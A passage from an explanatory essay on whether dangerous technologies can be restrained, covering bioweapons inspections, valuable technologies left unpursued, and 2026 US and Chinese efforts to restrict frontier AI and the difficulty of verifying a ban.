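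Without inspections, the honest side couldn't prove its honesty either. Ken Alibek, once deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections would have been difficult, because a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it doubted the system would catch cheats.

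People have also given up technologies that promised enormous benefits. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection from Katja Grace's research group, includes three cases that the group has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated benefit forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
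| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and public opposition, often after accidents |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives | Ethics boards were cautious |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the restraint on such technologies to social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom thank them for approving something good. Norms can give way quickly, though. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than 20-fold in two years.

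The biggest doubt about these cases is how tempted anyone was. Faster vaccine trials would have benefited the whole world, but the companies running them would have kept only a small part of the gain. The restraint may also have been a mistake, if the estimates of lives lost are roughly right. And nobody can secretly run a large nuclear power industry or cool the planet, so people who broke these norms would have been easy to catch, unlike a small group making a pathogen.

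### Restricting AI in 2026

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

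The government has therefore shown that it can make a company withdraw a model. But outsiders can't easily tell how well it judges the dangers, because officials were still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, The Information reported. A rule about release also does little about models that a company uses only internally. According to Axios, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November whether to keep future frontier models in-house, although Anthropic said this would not make a model safe.

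Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) criticises how much the bill would cover. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Inspectors might struggle to enforce even that, because AI already writes most of the leading companies' code.

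China's planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng). In October the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. These controls would restrict what foreigners get from Chinese companies, but not what the companies build. Some official writers do seem worried about AI itself. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

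None of these measures lets either country check what the other is training. Even companies in the same country may find it hard to slow down together. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press.

Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Inspectors could count chips instead. But if algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take only about 400 in five years, and a government could hide those in an ordinary building. A ban might also need every developer to obey it, because a single dangerous system might be enough to threaten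 the whole world. If ten developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten would obey is about 60 per cent.
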